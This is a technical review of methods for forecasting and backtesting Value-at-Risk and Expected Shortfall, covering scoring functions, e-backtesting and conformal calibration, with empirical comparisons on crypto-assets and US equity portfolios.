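Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that the pair of VaR and ES is elicitable even though ES alone is not. They described a whole family of scoring functions for the pair. One convenient member, for a VaR forecast $v$ and a positive ES forecast $s$, is

$$S(v, s, L) = \frac{1}{s}\left(v + \frac{\max(L-v,\,0)}{\alpha}\right) + \log s - 1.$$

The expression in brackets is a score for VaR alone, equivalent to the pinball loss. Its expected value is lowest when $v$ is the true VaR, and that lowest value is

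$$\mathrm{VaR} + \frac{\alpha(\mathrm{ES} - \mathrm{VaR})}{\alpha} = \mathrm{ES}.$$

For any positive number $a$, the sum $a/s + \log s$ is lowest at $s = a$, so for a given $v$ the expected score is lowest when $s$ equals the bracket's expected value. That value equals the true ES when $v$ is the true VaR, and is higher when $v$ is wrong in either direction. The expected score is therefore lowest when the forecaster reports the true VaR and the true ES. Because an error in $v$ also changes which $s$ scores best, the joint score does not measure ES accuracy alone.

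Comparing forecasts with the score also requires a lot of data. With normal losses and a correct VaR, an ES forecast that is 10% too low raises the expected score by only 0.0058. The Diebold–Mariano statistic would reach 1.96 on average after about 2,700 days, or nearly 11 years.

### Producing an ES forecast

ES is the average of the VaRs at all the more extreme levels:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du.$$

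In a GARCH model, the forecaster needs this average only for the standardised surprises, and multiplies it by the day's volatility. For normal surprises with quantile $q$ and density φ, the average is $\varphi(q)/\alpha$. For Student-t surprises with ν degrees of freedom, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}\;\frac{f(t)}{\alpha}\;\frac{\nu+t^2}{\nu-1},$$

where $t$ is the ordinary Student-t quantile and $f$ the density. The square root again rescales the variance to 1.

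With a Pareto tail, ES is VaR plus the mean excess above it. For a residual quantile $q$ above the threshold $u$, and ξ below 1, this gives

$$q + \frac{\beta + \xi(q-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

In the earlier example, 5% of residuals exceeded a threshold of 1.6, the shape was 0.2 and the scale 0.55. The 99% quantile was 2.64, so the average residual beyond it is

$$2.64 + \frac{0.55 + 0.2 \times 1.04}{0.8} = 3.59,$$

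and with a volatility of 1.28% the 99% ES is 4.6%. The table compares the three tails at that volatility, with an expected loss of zero.

| Distribution of surprises | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.98% | 2.99% | 3.41% |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 3.34% | 3.49% | 4.42% |
| Pareto tail, ξ = 0.2 | 3.39% | 3.58% | 4.60% |

ES depends much more on the shape parameter ξ than VaR does. Increasing ξ from 0 to 0.4 with everything else fixed raises the 99% VaR by 14% and the 99% ES by 51%. If ξ is 1 or more, ES is infinite. Filtered historical simulation estimates ES without a shape parameter by averaging the largest residuals (25 out of 1,000 at the 97.5% level), but one or two extreme values can dominate that average.

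An ordinary quantile regression produces only VaR. The forecaster can fit it at several levels and average the results, or fit VaR and ES together by choosing the coefficients that minimise the joint score. A simple version keeps a CAViaR equation for VaR and sets

$$\mathrm{ES}_t = (1 + e^{c})\,\mathrm{VaR}_t,$$

which needs only one extra coefficient and keeps ES above VaR whenever VaR is positive. It also fixes the ratio of the two, so it cannot follow a tail that gets heavier in a crisis. Andrew Patton and co-authors fitted more flexible equations in which the forecasts respond to the latest score. Ye and colleagues point out that the guarantees for such models hold only in large samples and depend on the equations being right.

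### Tests at the end of a fixed period

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed three ES tests in 2014. With $N$ exceedances of VaR in $T$ days, the first two statistics are

$$Z_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{I_t L_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}, \qquad Z_2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_t \frac{I_t L_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}.$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both have an expected value of zero if the forecasts are correct, and negative values suggest that the bank understates its risk. $Z_1$ divides by the actual number of exceedances, so it measures only their size. $Z_2$ divides by the expected number, so it also falls when there are too many exceedances. The third test uses the rank of each loss within the bank's forecast distribution.

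Suppose a bank has eight exceedances of its 97.5% VaR in 250 days, when 6.25 are expected, and these losses average 1.2 times the ES forecast. Then $Z_1$ is −0.2 and $Z_2$ is 1 − 8 × 1.2/6.25 = −0.54. With normal losses, $Z_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.40 in a sample of this size, and a 5% test rejects the forecasts when $Z_2$ is below about −0.7. The bank passes, but a ninth exceedance at 1.2 times the ES forecast would make it fail. To get an exact critical value, the reviewer has to simulate losses from the bank's forecast distributions, so the bank must store each day's whole distribution, not only its VaR and ES.

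The multinomial test, by Marie Kratz, Yen Lok and Alexander McNeil, replaces ES with VaR at several levels. Four evenly spaced levels from 97.5% upwards are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. They divide the worst 2.5% of outcomes into four bands, each with a probability of 0.625%. The reviewer counts the losses in each band and on all other days, and compares these counts with the expected ones:

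$$\sum_j \frac{(\text{observed}_j - \text{expected}_j)^2}{\text{expected}_j}.$$

If the forecasts are correct and the record is long, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the 5% critical value is 9.49. Over 1,000 days each band should contain 6.25 losses. Suppose the bands contain 3, 4, 5 and 13. There are then 25 exceedances of the 97.5% VaR, as expected, but the statistic is 10.0 and the test rejects the forecasts because too many of the losses are extreme.

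Each band is expected to contain only 1.6 losses in a single year, so the reviewer should simulate the critical value. The test also treats all losses beyond the most extreme level alike, so a loss of 5% and a loss of 50% both add one to the last band.

Nolde and Ziegel test ES in a way that resembles the dynamic quantile test. Each day, they compute

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t - \mathrm{ES}_t + \frac{\max(L_t - \mathrm{VaR}_t,\,0)}{\alpha}.$$

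If both forecasts are correct, this quantity has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before, so earlier information should not predict it. The reviewer tests it together with the centred hit, because a wrong VaR forecast can move the quantity's average away from zero even when the ES forecast is right.

### Evidence that a supervisor can check every day

All these tests assume that the reviewer fixes the sample length in advance. A supervisor who ran a 5% test every day and acted on the first rejection would have much more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Wang developed e-backtesting with Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel to solve this problem.

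An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. For VaR, the daily e-value is

$$X_t = \frac{\mathbf{1}[L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t]}{\alpha}.$$

At the 99% level, the e-value is 100 after an exceedance and zero otherwise. If the reported VaR is at or above the true one, the chance of an exceedance is at most 1%, so the expected e-value is at most 1.

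The supervisor combines the days as if betting against the bank. Starting with wealth $M_0 = 1$, the supervisor stakes a fraction $\lambda_t$ of it each day and keeps the rest:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,(1 - \lambda_t + \lambda_t X_t).$$

With a constant stake of 1%, the supervisor's wealth is multiplied by 1.99 on a day when the loss exceeds the 99% VaR and by 0.99 on any other day. A supervisor who starts with wealth of 1 has 0.66 after 250 days with three exceedances, and 5.3 after 250 days with six. If the true exceedance rate is 2%, a stake of about 1% makes wealth grow fastest. At the average growth rate, wealth then doubles in about 180 days and grows tenfold in about 590.

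For ES, the e-value depends on the size of the loss:

$$X_t = \frac{\max(L_t - \mathrm{VaR}_t,\,0)}{\alpha\,(\mathrm{ES}_t - \mathrm{VaR}_t)}.$$

If the reported VaR is correct, the numerator's expected value is α times the true gap between ES and VaR. The expected e-value is then the true gap divided by the reported gap, which exceeds 1 only if the bank understates ES. If the bank reports a 97.5% VaR of 2.5% and an ES of 3.2%, a loss of 2.6% gives an e-value of 5.7 and a loss of 4% gives 86. The VaR e-value would be 40 in both cases.

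Daily checking is valid because every bet is fair or unfavourable if the bank's forecasts are adequate. Suppose that the supervisor stops betting as soon as wealth reaches 10. Expected wealth under this rule is still at most 1. It would be above 1 if wealth had more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the chance is at most 10%. By the same argument, the chance of ever reaching any level $c$ is at most $1/c$. This holds for any distribution of losses, any dependence between them, and any rule for the stake that uses only earlier information.

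Wang uses levels of 2, 5 and 10 as minor, substantial and strong evidence. The false alarm rates at these levels are guaranteed only not to exceed 50%, 20% and 10%, although they are usually much lower in samples of moderate size. A level of 2 or 5 therefore suits an early warning better than a final rejection.

The stake affects how quickly the supervisor detects a bad model. Wang chooses the stake that would have made wealth grow fastest, using either past e-values or past losses combined with today's forecasts. Wang also averages the wealth from these two strategies. The best stakes for VaR and ES are usually below 10%. Wang caps them at 50%, because a supervisor who staked everything would have nothing left after the first day without an exceedance.

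The ES version also needs a good VaR forecast. A bank can safely raise both forecasts by the same amount or percentage, since the expected e-value stays at or below 1. But if it raises only its VaR forecast until VaR nearly equals ES, the denominator shrinks and a single exceedance can produce a very large e-value. If a bank understates ES, the expected e-value is above 1 whatever VaR it forecasts. The method does not test whether ES is too high, which is much harder.

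In *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures*, Jiao, Wang and Zhao (2025) instead bet on the daily difference between two models' scores. A supervisor can use this method to compare a bank's model with a standard one at any time, without fixing the length of the comparison in advance.

### Testing ES without a VaR forecast

A supervisor may have only the bank's ES forecasts. Wang and Yu (2026) show in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* that estimating the missing VaR and putting it in the formula does not work, because any error in the estimate pushes the expected e-value above 1 even when the ES forecast is exactly right. With normal losses, a 97.5% VaR estimate that is 8% too low gives an expected e-value of 1.06, so wealth can grow even though the forecast is correct. Counting losses above the ES forecast is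 a valid test, because such losses should occur on at most 2.5% of days, but it can miss a bank whose extreme losses have become larger without becoming more frequent.

Wang and Yu instead calculate the supervisor's wealth for every plausible VaR and use the lowest result. If the true VaR is among them, the lowest wealth can't exceed the wealth from betting with the true VaR, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

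For independent losses from one distribution, the candidate values for VaR lie between a lower confidence limit, estimated from an initial period, and the reported ES. For dependent losses, each candidate combines a set of AR-GARCH parameters, which determine the expected loss and volatility, with a quantile for the standardised surprises. One candidate must match the true VaR throughout the test. The surprises need not be independent or follow a known distribution, but the guarantee fails if volatility behaves in a way that no candidate captures. The proof also needs a technical condition on the reported ES.

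Taking the lowest wealth makes the test slower to detect understated risk, so a supervisor should use VaR forecasts instead when reliable ones are available.

### What conformal methods can control

Conformal calibration normally controls how often losses exceed a bound. Conformal risk control extends it to the average of any bounded penalty that never rises when the forecast rises. Let $\ell_i(c)$ be the penalty on calibration day $i$ after adding $c$ to the forecast, and let $B$ be the largest possible penalty. The bank chooses the smallest $c$ for which

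$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(c) + B}{n+1} \le \text{budget}.$$

The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible result on the next day. If the days are exchangeable, the next day's expected penalty is within the budget. When the penalty is one for an exceedance and zero otherwise, the procedure is split conformal calibration.

Ye and colleagues designed a penalty that also depends on the size of the exceedance. They divide the excess over VaR by the model's forecast of the gap between ES and VaR, and cap the result because their proof requires a bounded penalty. The method adds the same amount to both forecasts, so it never changes the gap between them.

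It therefore doesn't control the error in the ES forecast. Suppose the true VaR and ES are 2% and 3%, and a model forecasts 1.8% and 2.3%. Adding 0.2 percentage points to both forecasts corrects VaR but leaves ES half a point too low, while adding 0.7 points corrects ES but leaves VaR half a point too high. Ye and colleagues state that their guarantee is informative about ES only if the forecast gap between VaR and ES is reliable.

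They tested the method on daily data for eight exchange rates and Bitcoin, and on the financial series in a public forecasting benchmark. A neural network forecast the quantiles, and every calibration method corrected the same forecasts, so differences in the results came only from calibration. The method weighted past days using market regimes that Ye and colleagues identified from the previous month's release of US macroeconomic data, which kept later information out of the forecasts.

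Losses exceeded the corrected VaR on 2.51% of days, against a target of 2.50%, and the Acerbi–Székely statistic stayed within 0.05 of zero. The average joint score was 0.431, compared with 0.439 and 0.441 for the strongest conformal baselines. The gain of about 2% over the baseline that weights past observations was not significant at the 5% level. The gain was nearly 4% in turbulent regimes, where a penalty for large exceedances should help most.

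Financial losses are not exchangeable, so the theory adds an allowance for dependence and changing markets, as in other weighted conformal methods. Capping the penalty adds to this allowance when tails are heavy. If $D$ measures the total drift and dependence and losses have $p$ finite moments, the extra expected penalty is of order $D^{(p-1)/p}$. With $D$ = 1% and $p$ = 3, that is 4.6%, ignoring constants, so even modest drift could add more than a budget of 2.5%. A bank also can't calculate $D$ from its single history of losses without further assumptions.

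## What head-to-head comparisons have found

*Value-at-Risk Prediction* (Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella, 2006), the classic comparison of VaR methods, tested existing methods and some new ones on more than 30 years of daily returns on the Nasdaq Composite index. A heavy-tailed GARCH model combined with an extreme value tail, much like McNeil and Frey's two-step method, did best. CAViaR models did poorly. Most of the methods performed inadequately, although several were acceptable under the regulators' rules of the time, which relied on a weak test using one year of data.

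Kuester and colleagues used a single index, and their study predates the use of conformal methods for VaR. The two most informative later comparisons are Fantazzini's study of crypto-assets and Schmitt's study of US shares. Their results seem at first to conflict.

### Four thousand crypto-assets

Fantazzini collected daily prices from July 2010 to January 2024 for 4,000 crypto-assets, each with at least 730 days of data. The main benchmark was a GARCH(1,1) model with Student-t errors, first fitted to 365 days of data and then refitted daily on all data to date. A second benchmark used each day's opening, high, low and closing prices to forecast volatility and assumed normal errors.

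The four conformal methods were all feedback methods. One was DtACI, under its earlier name FACI. AgACI also runs ACI with eight step sizes, but it combines the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately. SF-OGD adjusts the width of the interval directly and scales its steps by the size of earlier adjustments. SAOCP keeps starting new copies of SF-OGD, retires old ones and gives more weight to those that have performed well. The table shows the results for 99% VaR. Ranks run from 1 (lowest pinball loss) to 6 and are averaged over assets. The last column gives the share of assets for which the method stayed in the model confidence set.

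| Method | Average exceedance rate | Pass Kupiec's test | Pass Christoffersen's joint test | Average rank | In confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgACI | 0.96% | 88.4% | 78.5% | 4.13 | 69% |
| DtACI (FACI) | 0.92% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 4.33 | 62% |
| SF-OGD | 0.94% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 3.72 | 69% |
| SAOCP | 0.96% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 3.37 | 75% |
| GARCH | 1.27% | 67.8% | 73.1% | 2.17 | 93% |
| Daily price range | 1.33% | 56.0% | 60.2% | 3.29 | 78% |

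The feedback methods have the most accurate coverage, while GARCH has the lowest pinball loss. The ranking includes only assets for which every model converged, which favours GARCH but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The results of the two tests suggest a better explanation. Under GARCH, more assets pass the joint test than the rate test alone, so its main fault is setting the bound at the wrong level rather than producing clustered exceedances. Under AgACI and DtACI, the pass rate is about nine or ten percentage points lower on the joint test than on the rate test, which suggests that exceedances cluster. The pinball loss favours GARCH because it penalises bad timing more than a slightly low bound. The feedback methods have good exceedance rates partly because they adjust their bounds towards the target rate.

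Results for Bitcoin, which has the longest record, show the same conflict. Fantazzini added the symmetric CAViaR model for this asset. The pinball losses below are in the study's units, and a p-value under 5% means the joint test rejects the forecasts.

| Method | Exceedance rate, 99% VaR | Joint test p-value | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgACI | 0.96% | Under 0.01% | 8.99 |
| DtACI (FACI) | 1.27% | Under 0.01% | 8.86 |
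| SF-OGD | 1.22% | 3.5% | 8.76 |
| SAOCP | 1.20% | 38% | 8.27 |
| GARCH | 1.64% | 0.04% | 7.91 |
| CAViaR | 0.72% | 11% | 8.33 |

GARCH had 64% more exceedances than intended and still had the lowest pinball loss, although the differences were small enough for every method to stay in the confidence set. Fantazzini concludes that all four feedback methods modelled the loss tail properly. The multinomial test supports this, but it ignores timing, and three of the four failed the joint test at 99%. (The study prints the same exceedance rates and p-values for the feedback methods on Ethereum, which must be a copying error. The percentages fit Bitcoin's number of test days and not Ethereum's.)

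### Where GARCH broke down

GARCH did worst on the smallest assets. Among the quarter of assets with the lowest market value, its average exceedance rate was 1.59% and it passed Kupiec's test for only 58% of assets, compared with 94% for DtACI and 96% for SF-OGD. In the extreme case of a tiny asset called Bubble, returns fell below GARCH's 99% bound on 3.73% of days, and GARCH's pinball loss was a third higher than DtACI's. When the volatility model fails this badly, the feedback method has both better coverage and lower pinball loss.

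The average exceedance rate can also be close to the target when a method fails for many individual assets. For the quarter of assets with the highest market value, GARCH's average rate was 0.88%, slightly below the target, but it passed Kupiec's test for only 71% of them, so some must have had far too many exceedances and others far too few.

Longer records didn't improve GARCH's coverage. Its average exceedance rate was 1.37% for assets with at least 1,613 days of data and 1.19% for those with 837 to 1,038 days. Fantazzini attributes this to structural breaks, which is plausible because the model was fitted to all past data and has only one long-run level of volatility. Fitting it to a rolling window might have worked better.

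High pass rates on the shortest records are weak evidence for any method. An asset with 731 days of data has only 366 test days, and over that period a 99% VaR forecast passes Kupiec's test with anywhere from one to seven exceedances.

### What the crypto study did not compare

The feedback methods started from a very crude forecast. They predicted the next return from the previous day's return, placed an interval around that prediction, and did not divide past errors by volatility. The intervals therefore adjusted to the market almost entirely through the feedback. Because GARCH had a good volatility forecast but no conformal correction, the study can't show whether feedback beats GARCH when both start from the same forecast.

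SAOCP and DtACI did worse when Fantazzini replaced a simpler forecast of the next return with a small neural network. The share of assets for which SAOCP stayed in the 99% confidence set fell from 75% to 48%, and DtACI's share fell from 62% to 37%. The network probably added more noise than information, because the direction of returns is hard to predict.

Three of the four methods also used symmetric intervals, while AgACI can set the two ends separately. With DtACI's 95% interval, returns fell below the lower end on 2.23% of days and rose above the upper end on 2.83%. The total of 5.06% is very close to the 5% target, but the lower end was breached less often than the 2.5% intended for a 97.5% VaR. The VaR forecast was therefore slightly too cautious in this sample, because large gains were more common than equally large losses.

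Fantazzini notes that the feedback methods had better exceedance rates and GARCH had better scores, and suggests combining forecasts in future work. One way to combine their strengths is to apply a conformal correction to a GARCH forecast, and Schmitt's tests included this.

### Three base forecasters and six corrections

Schmitt's main series is a value-weighted index of the US stock market. The test runs from January 2018 to December 2024, 1,751 trading days that include the Covid crash and the rise in interest rates in 2022. There are three base forecasters:

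- historical simulation on the past 500 days
- GARCH(1,1) with Student-t errors, refitted every 21 days on the past ten years
- quantile regression with gradient-boosted trees, using past returns, volatility and price ranges

Each forecast was tested alone and with six conformal corrections. Three are feedback methods: ACI, DtACI and a version of conformal PID control that doesn't forecast the scores. The other three take a quantile of recent errors. One weights the errors equally in a sliding window, one weights them by age, and one weights them by both age and similarity of market conditions. None of the six scales the amount it adds to the base forecast by volatility.

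Each cell below gives the exceedance rate of the 99% VaR, the average VaR as a percentage of the portfolio, and the result of the dynamic quantile (DQ) test at the 5% level.

| Correction | Historical simulation | GARCH | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83%, 3.41%, fail | 1.94%, 2.60%, fail | 4.05%, 1.98%, fail |
| Sliding window | 1.71%, 4.30%, fail | 0.97%, 3.29%, pass | 0.91%, 3.72%, fail |
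| ACI | 1.48%, 4.57%, fail | 1.14%, 3.30%, pass | 1.14%, 3.79%, pass |
| DtACI | 1.88%, 3.25%, fail | 1.54%, 2.99%, fail | 1.66%, 2.99%, fail |
| PID | 1.48%, 3.65%, fail | 1.09%, 3.42%, fail | 1.26%, 3.08%, fail |
| Age weights | 0.86%, 4.93%, fail | 0.86%, 3.25%, pass | 0.91%, 3.75%, fail |
| Age and similarity weights | 0.63%, 5.21%, fail | 0.63%, 3.81%, pass | 0.80%, 3.13%, fail |

Without correction, all three forecasts had too many exceedances. The boosted trees were the worst, with 71 against an expected 17.5. Most corrections brought the exceedance rate close to 1%. However, Kupiec's test still rejected correct coverage for DtACI with every base forecaster, and for the sliding window with historical simulation. Historical simulation had one more exceedance with DtACI than without correction.

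The choice of base forecaster mattered more than the choice of correction. With age weights, historical simulation and GARCH both had 15 exceedances, but GARCH's average bound was about a third lower, at 3.25% compared with 4.93%. The plain sliding window, the simplest of the six corrections, was enough for GARCH to pass both the rate test and the DQ test.

A forecast can fail the DQ test because its overall exceedance rate is wrong or because its exceedances are predictable. GARCH failed before correction and usually passed afterwards. This suggests that its main problem was the level of the bound, which an additive correction can fix. Historical simulation failed with every correction because its bound is too low when volatility is high, and adding a slowly changing amount doesn't make the bound follow volatility. Schmitt concludes that a conformal correction complements a model of changing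 risk but does not replace one.

The tests are more demanding at 97.5%, where a correct forecast would have about 44 exceedances. Only GARCH with age and similarity weights passed the DQ test at that level, with a p-value of 15%. Some forecasts may therefore have passed at 99% only because there were too few exceedances to reject them.

### Calm days and turbulent days

Schmitt also sorted the days into five equal groups by recent volatility. The table shows the rates for the calmest and most volatile groups, converted to numbers of exceedances. A correct 99% VaR would be exceeded on about 3.5 days in each group.

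| Correction | Historical simulation, calmest | Historical simulation, most volatile | GARCH, calmest | GARCH, most volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 6 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| ACI | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| DtACI | 11 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| PID | 8 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Age weights | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Age and similarity weights | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

With historical simulation, the weighted methods did better in the most volatile group than feedback, which reacts only after exceedances. But the best weighted method had only five fewer exceedances than ACI, and its average bound was 14% higher, which would have prevented some exceedances whatever the timing.

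With GARCH, the problem moves to the calm days, which Schmitt says little about. The sliding window and ACI each had ten exceedances in the calmest group. A correct forecast would have ten or more in a group of that size only about 0.3% of the time, yet both forecasts passed the DQ test. The exceedances probably occur because GARCH sets a low bound after a quiet month, so a sudden shock exceeds it. Scaling the correction by volatility would make this worse because it would shrink the correction on those days. Similarity weights halved the number of exceedances to five, so they may be useful for a GARCH forecast too, although part of that improvement again comes from a higher bound overall.

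### Sixteen portfolios

A single index has too few exceedances to support firm conclusions, so Schmitt repeated the test on ten industry portfolios and six portfolios sorted by company size and book-to-market ratio. Each cell below gives the average distance between the exceedance rate and 1%, in percentage points, and the number of portfolios out of 16 that passed the DQ test.

| Correction | Historical simulation | GARCH | Boosted trees |
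|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68, 0 pass | 0.72, 4 pass | 3.32, 0 pass |
| Sliding window | 0.53, 0 pass | 0.21, 14 pass | 0.11, 2 pass |
| ACI | 0.33, 0 pass | 0.11, 13 pass | 0.10, 5 pass |
| DtACI | 0.83, 0 pass | 0.56, 2 pass | 0.63, 2 pass |
| PID | 0.34, 0 pass | 0.13, 10 pass | 0.17, 6 pass |
| Age weights | 0.22, 0 pass | 0.16, 13 pass | 0.14, 6 pass |
| Age and similarity weights | 0.40, 1 pass | 0.47, 13 pass | 0.10, 4 pass |

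A correct forecast would pass a 5% test on about 15 of the 16 portfolios, so GARCH with the sliding window, ACI or either kind of weights comes close. The boosted trees had equally good exceedance rates after correction but rarely passed the DQ test. The 16 results are not independent, however, because the portfolios cover the same seven years and the two sets of portfolios divide up many of the same shares.

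Similarity weights again helped historical simulation under stress. In the most volatile fifth of days, they gave an average exceedance rate of 0.82%, compared with 1.64% for ACI. Their average VaR was higher, at 6.27% compared with 5.21%. Switching to GARCH and correcting it with ACI gave an exceedance rate of 0.54% on the most volatile days, with an average VaR of only 3.99%. A bank would therefore do better to replace a slow base forecaster if it can, and use similarity weights mainly when it can't.

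The advantage of similarity weighting over feedback from past errors, as used in adaptive conformal inference (ACI), also nearly disappears at the 97.5% level. In stress periods, losses exceeded the bound 1.91% of the time with similarity weights and 2.05% of the time with ACI. Both rates were below the 2.5% target, and the weighted method's average bound was 29% higher than ACI's.

### How much capital the weights save

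Schmitt reports that, with boosted trees, similarity weights cut the average bound on the index by 17% compared with age weights, from 3.75% to 3.13%. But the two methods had different settings. When the age-weighted method used the same window and rate of decay as the similarity-weighted one, its average bound was 3.23%, so the similarity weights themselves reduced the bound by only about 3%. Most of the remaining reduction came from giving more weight to older data.

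On the 16 portfolios the saving was 12%, again with different settings. The method with the lower bound had more exceedances under stress (1.30% against 1.04%) and passed the DQ test on four portfolios, while the other method passed on six. Schmitt doesn't report pinball losses, so it's unclear whether the lower bound was a better forecast or just less cautious.

The decay rate had a larger effect. With historical simulation on the index, increasing λ from 0.002 to 0.01 lowered the exceedance rate to 0.29% and raised the average bound to 7.44%, because the correction is then at or near the largest error in the window. A bank could easily mistake the low exceedance rate for success.

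Even the chosen settings could be too cautious. For GARCH with similarity weights, the 95% interval for the exceedance rate, computed by resampling blocks of days, was 0.17% to 0.80%, entirely below the target. ACI's interval was 0.69% to 1.37%. The caution is partly due to the criterion used to select the settings, which added a penalty for periods with too many exceedances but none for periods with too few.

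### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In Fantazzini's study, feedback methods with a crude forecast pass the tests more often than GARCH does. In Schmitt's study, feedback on a crude forecast never passes the DQ test, and the best results come from methods that start with a GARCH forecast. The following explanation of how these findings fit together is an interpretation that neither study tests directly.

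In both studies, losses exceeded the 99% bound from uncorrected GARCH too often. Fantazzini did not correct the forecast. Schmitt did, and found that the level of the bound was fairly easy to correct for US shares. GARCH's apparently poor performance in Fantazzini's study was therefore largely due to the uncorrected level.

They also used different tests. Fantazzini used Christoffersen's test but not the DQ test, which can detect slower patterns, so it is unclear how many of the feedback methods' passes would hold under the DQ test. The Bitcoin results suggest that fewer would, because three of the four failed even the weaker Christoffersen test over about 4,570 days.

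Results also depend on the assets. A volatility model works well for a broad share index, which has persistent volatility and a long, clean record. Many small crypto-assets have short histories, abrupt jumps and prices that may hardly reflect real trading. GARCH can fail on such data, while a feedback rule still works because it has almost no parameters to estimate.

The results for DtACI are harder to reconcile, since it passed Kupiec's test for 94% of crypto-assets in Fantazzini's study but failed with all three base forecasters on the US index in Schmitt's. The difference may come from how each study set up the method. Schmitt gave it 252 days of one-sided errors, of which only two or three are in the worst 1%. Fantazzini used all past errors, counted large gains as well as large losses, and aimed for a 98% interval, so the method had many more extreme errors to work with and each miss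 moved it less relative to its target.

### Flexible models and other evidence

Results for machine learning are more mixed. Buse, Görgen and Schienle compared methods on 105 major cryptocurrencies and found that random forests adapted to predict quantiles outperformed quantile regression, GARCH-type models and CAViaR. By contrast, the boosted trees did poorly on US shares, where losses exceeded their uncorrected 99% VaR four times as often as intended. These results come from different models and different markets. Either model needs testing on later data before a bank relies on it.

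After correction, the trees were competitive by some measures. With similarity weights, the trees had an average bound of 3.13% on the index and 14 exceedances, compared with 3.25% and 15 for GARCH with age weights. But only the GARCH forecast passed the DQ test. With ACI, both had 20 exceedances and the trees' average bound was 15% higher. The trees used only past returns, volatility and price ranges, information that GARCH mostly captures. They might do better with predictors that GARCH can't use.

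Other studies support correcting a reasonable forecast instead of replacing it. In Cuonzo and Deliu's fund data, one-sided corrections brought GARCH closer to its target. Ye and colleagues' correction slightly improved a neural network's joint VaR and ES score. The gains tend to be small when the original forecast is good, as with Zhong's CAViaR model.

Growth-at-Risk applies the same idea outside finance. It is a low quantile of a country's future economic growth, which policymakers use to measure the danger of a severe recession. Bogani and colleagues found that conformal correction improved quantile regression forecasts of it. The main constraint is data, since 40 years of quarterly figures contain only 160 observations, eight of them in the worst 5%. Differences between methods at more extreme levels would be very hard to establish.

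### Choosing a method

No study has compared all the main methods across markets, tail levels and sample sizes. The table is therefore a judgement about where to start, based on these comparisons and each method's data requirements. A bank should still test the method it chooses against a simple benchmark on its own losses.

| Situation | Reasonable starting point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid shares or indices, 1,000 or more days, 95% to 99% VaR | GARCH with filtered historical simulation, or GARCH corrected with a sliding window of about 500 errors | Shocks that end a calm period |
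| Short or erratic records on which GARCH fits fail | A one-sided feedback method around a simple forecast | Raises the bound mainly after losses have exceeded it |
| 99.9% VaR or beyond | A Pareto tail fitted to GARCH residuals or to another model's errors | Depends on an uncertain tail shape and has no distribution-free guarantee |
| Volatility changes quickly and the base forecaster can't be replaced | Errors weighted by age and market conditions | Higher average bound, and few similar days in a new kind of crisis |
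| Gradual, lasting change that no predictor signals | Slowly declining age weights, or ACI with a small step size | At 99%, fast adaptation produces extreme or infinite bounds |
| Many informative predictors and a long record | A quantile forest or boosted trees, corrected on later held-out days | Too few tail losses to learn from, and often far too many exceedances without correction |
| Option portfolios with a trusted simulator | A quantile forest trained on simulated losses, with split conformal calibration | No protection if the simulator is wrong |
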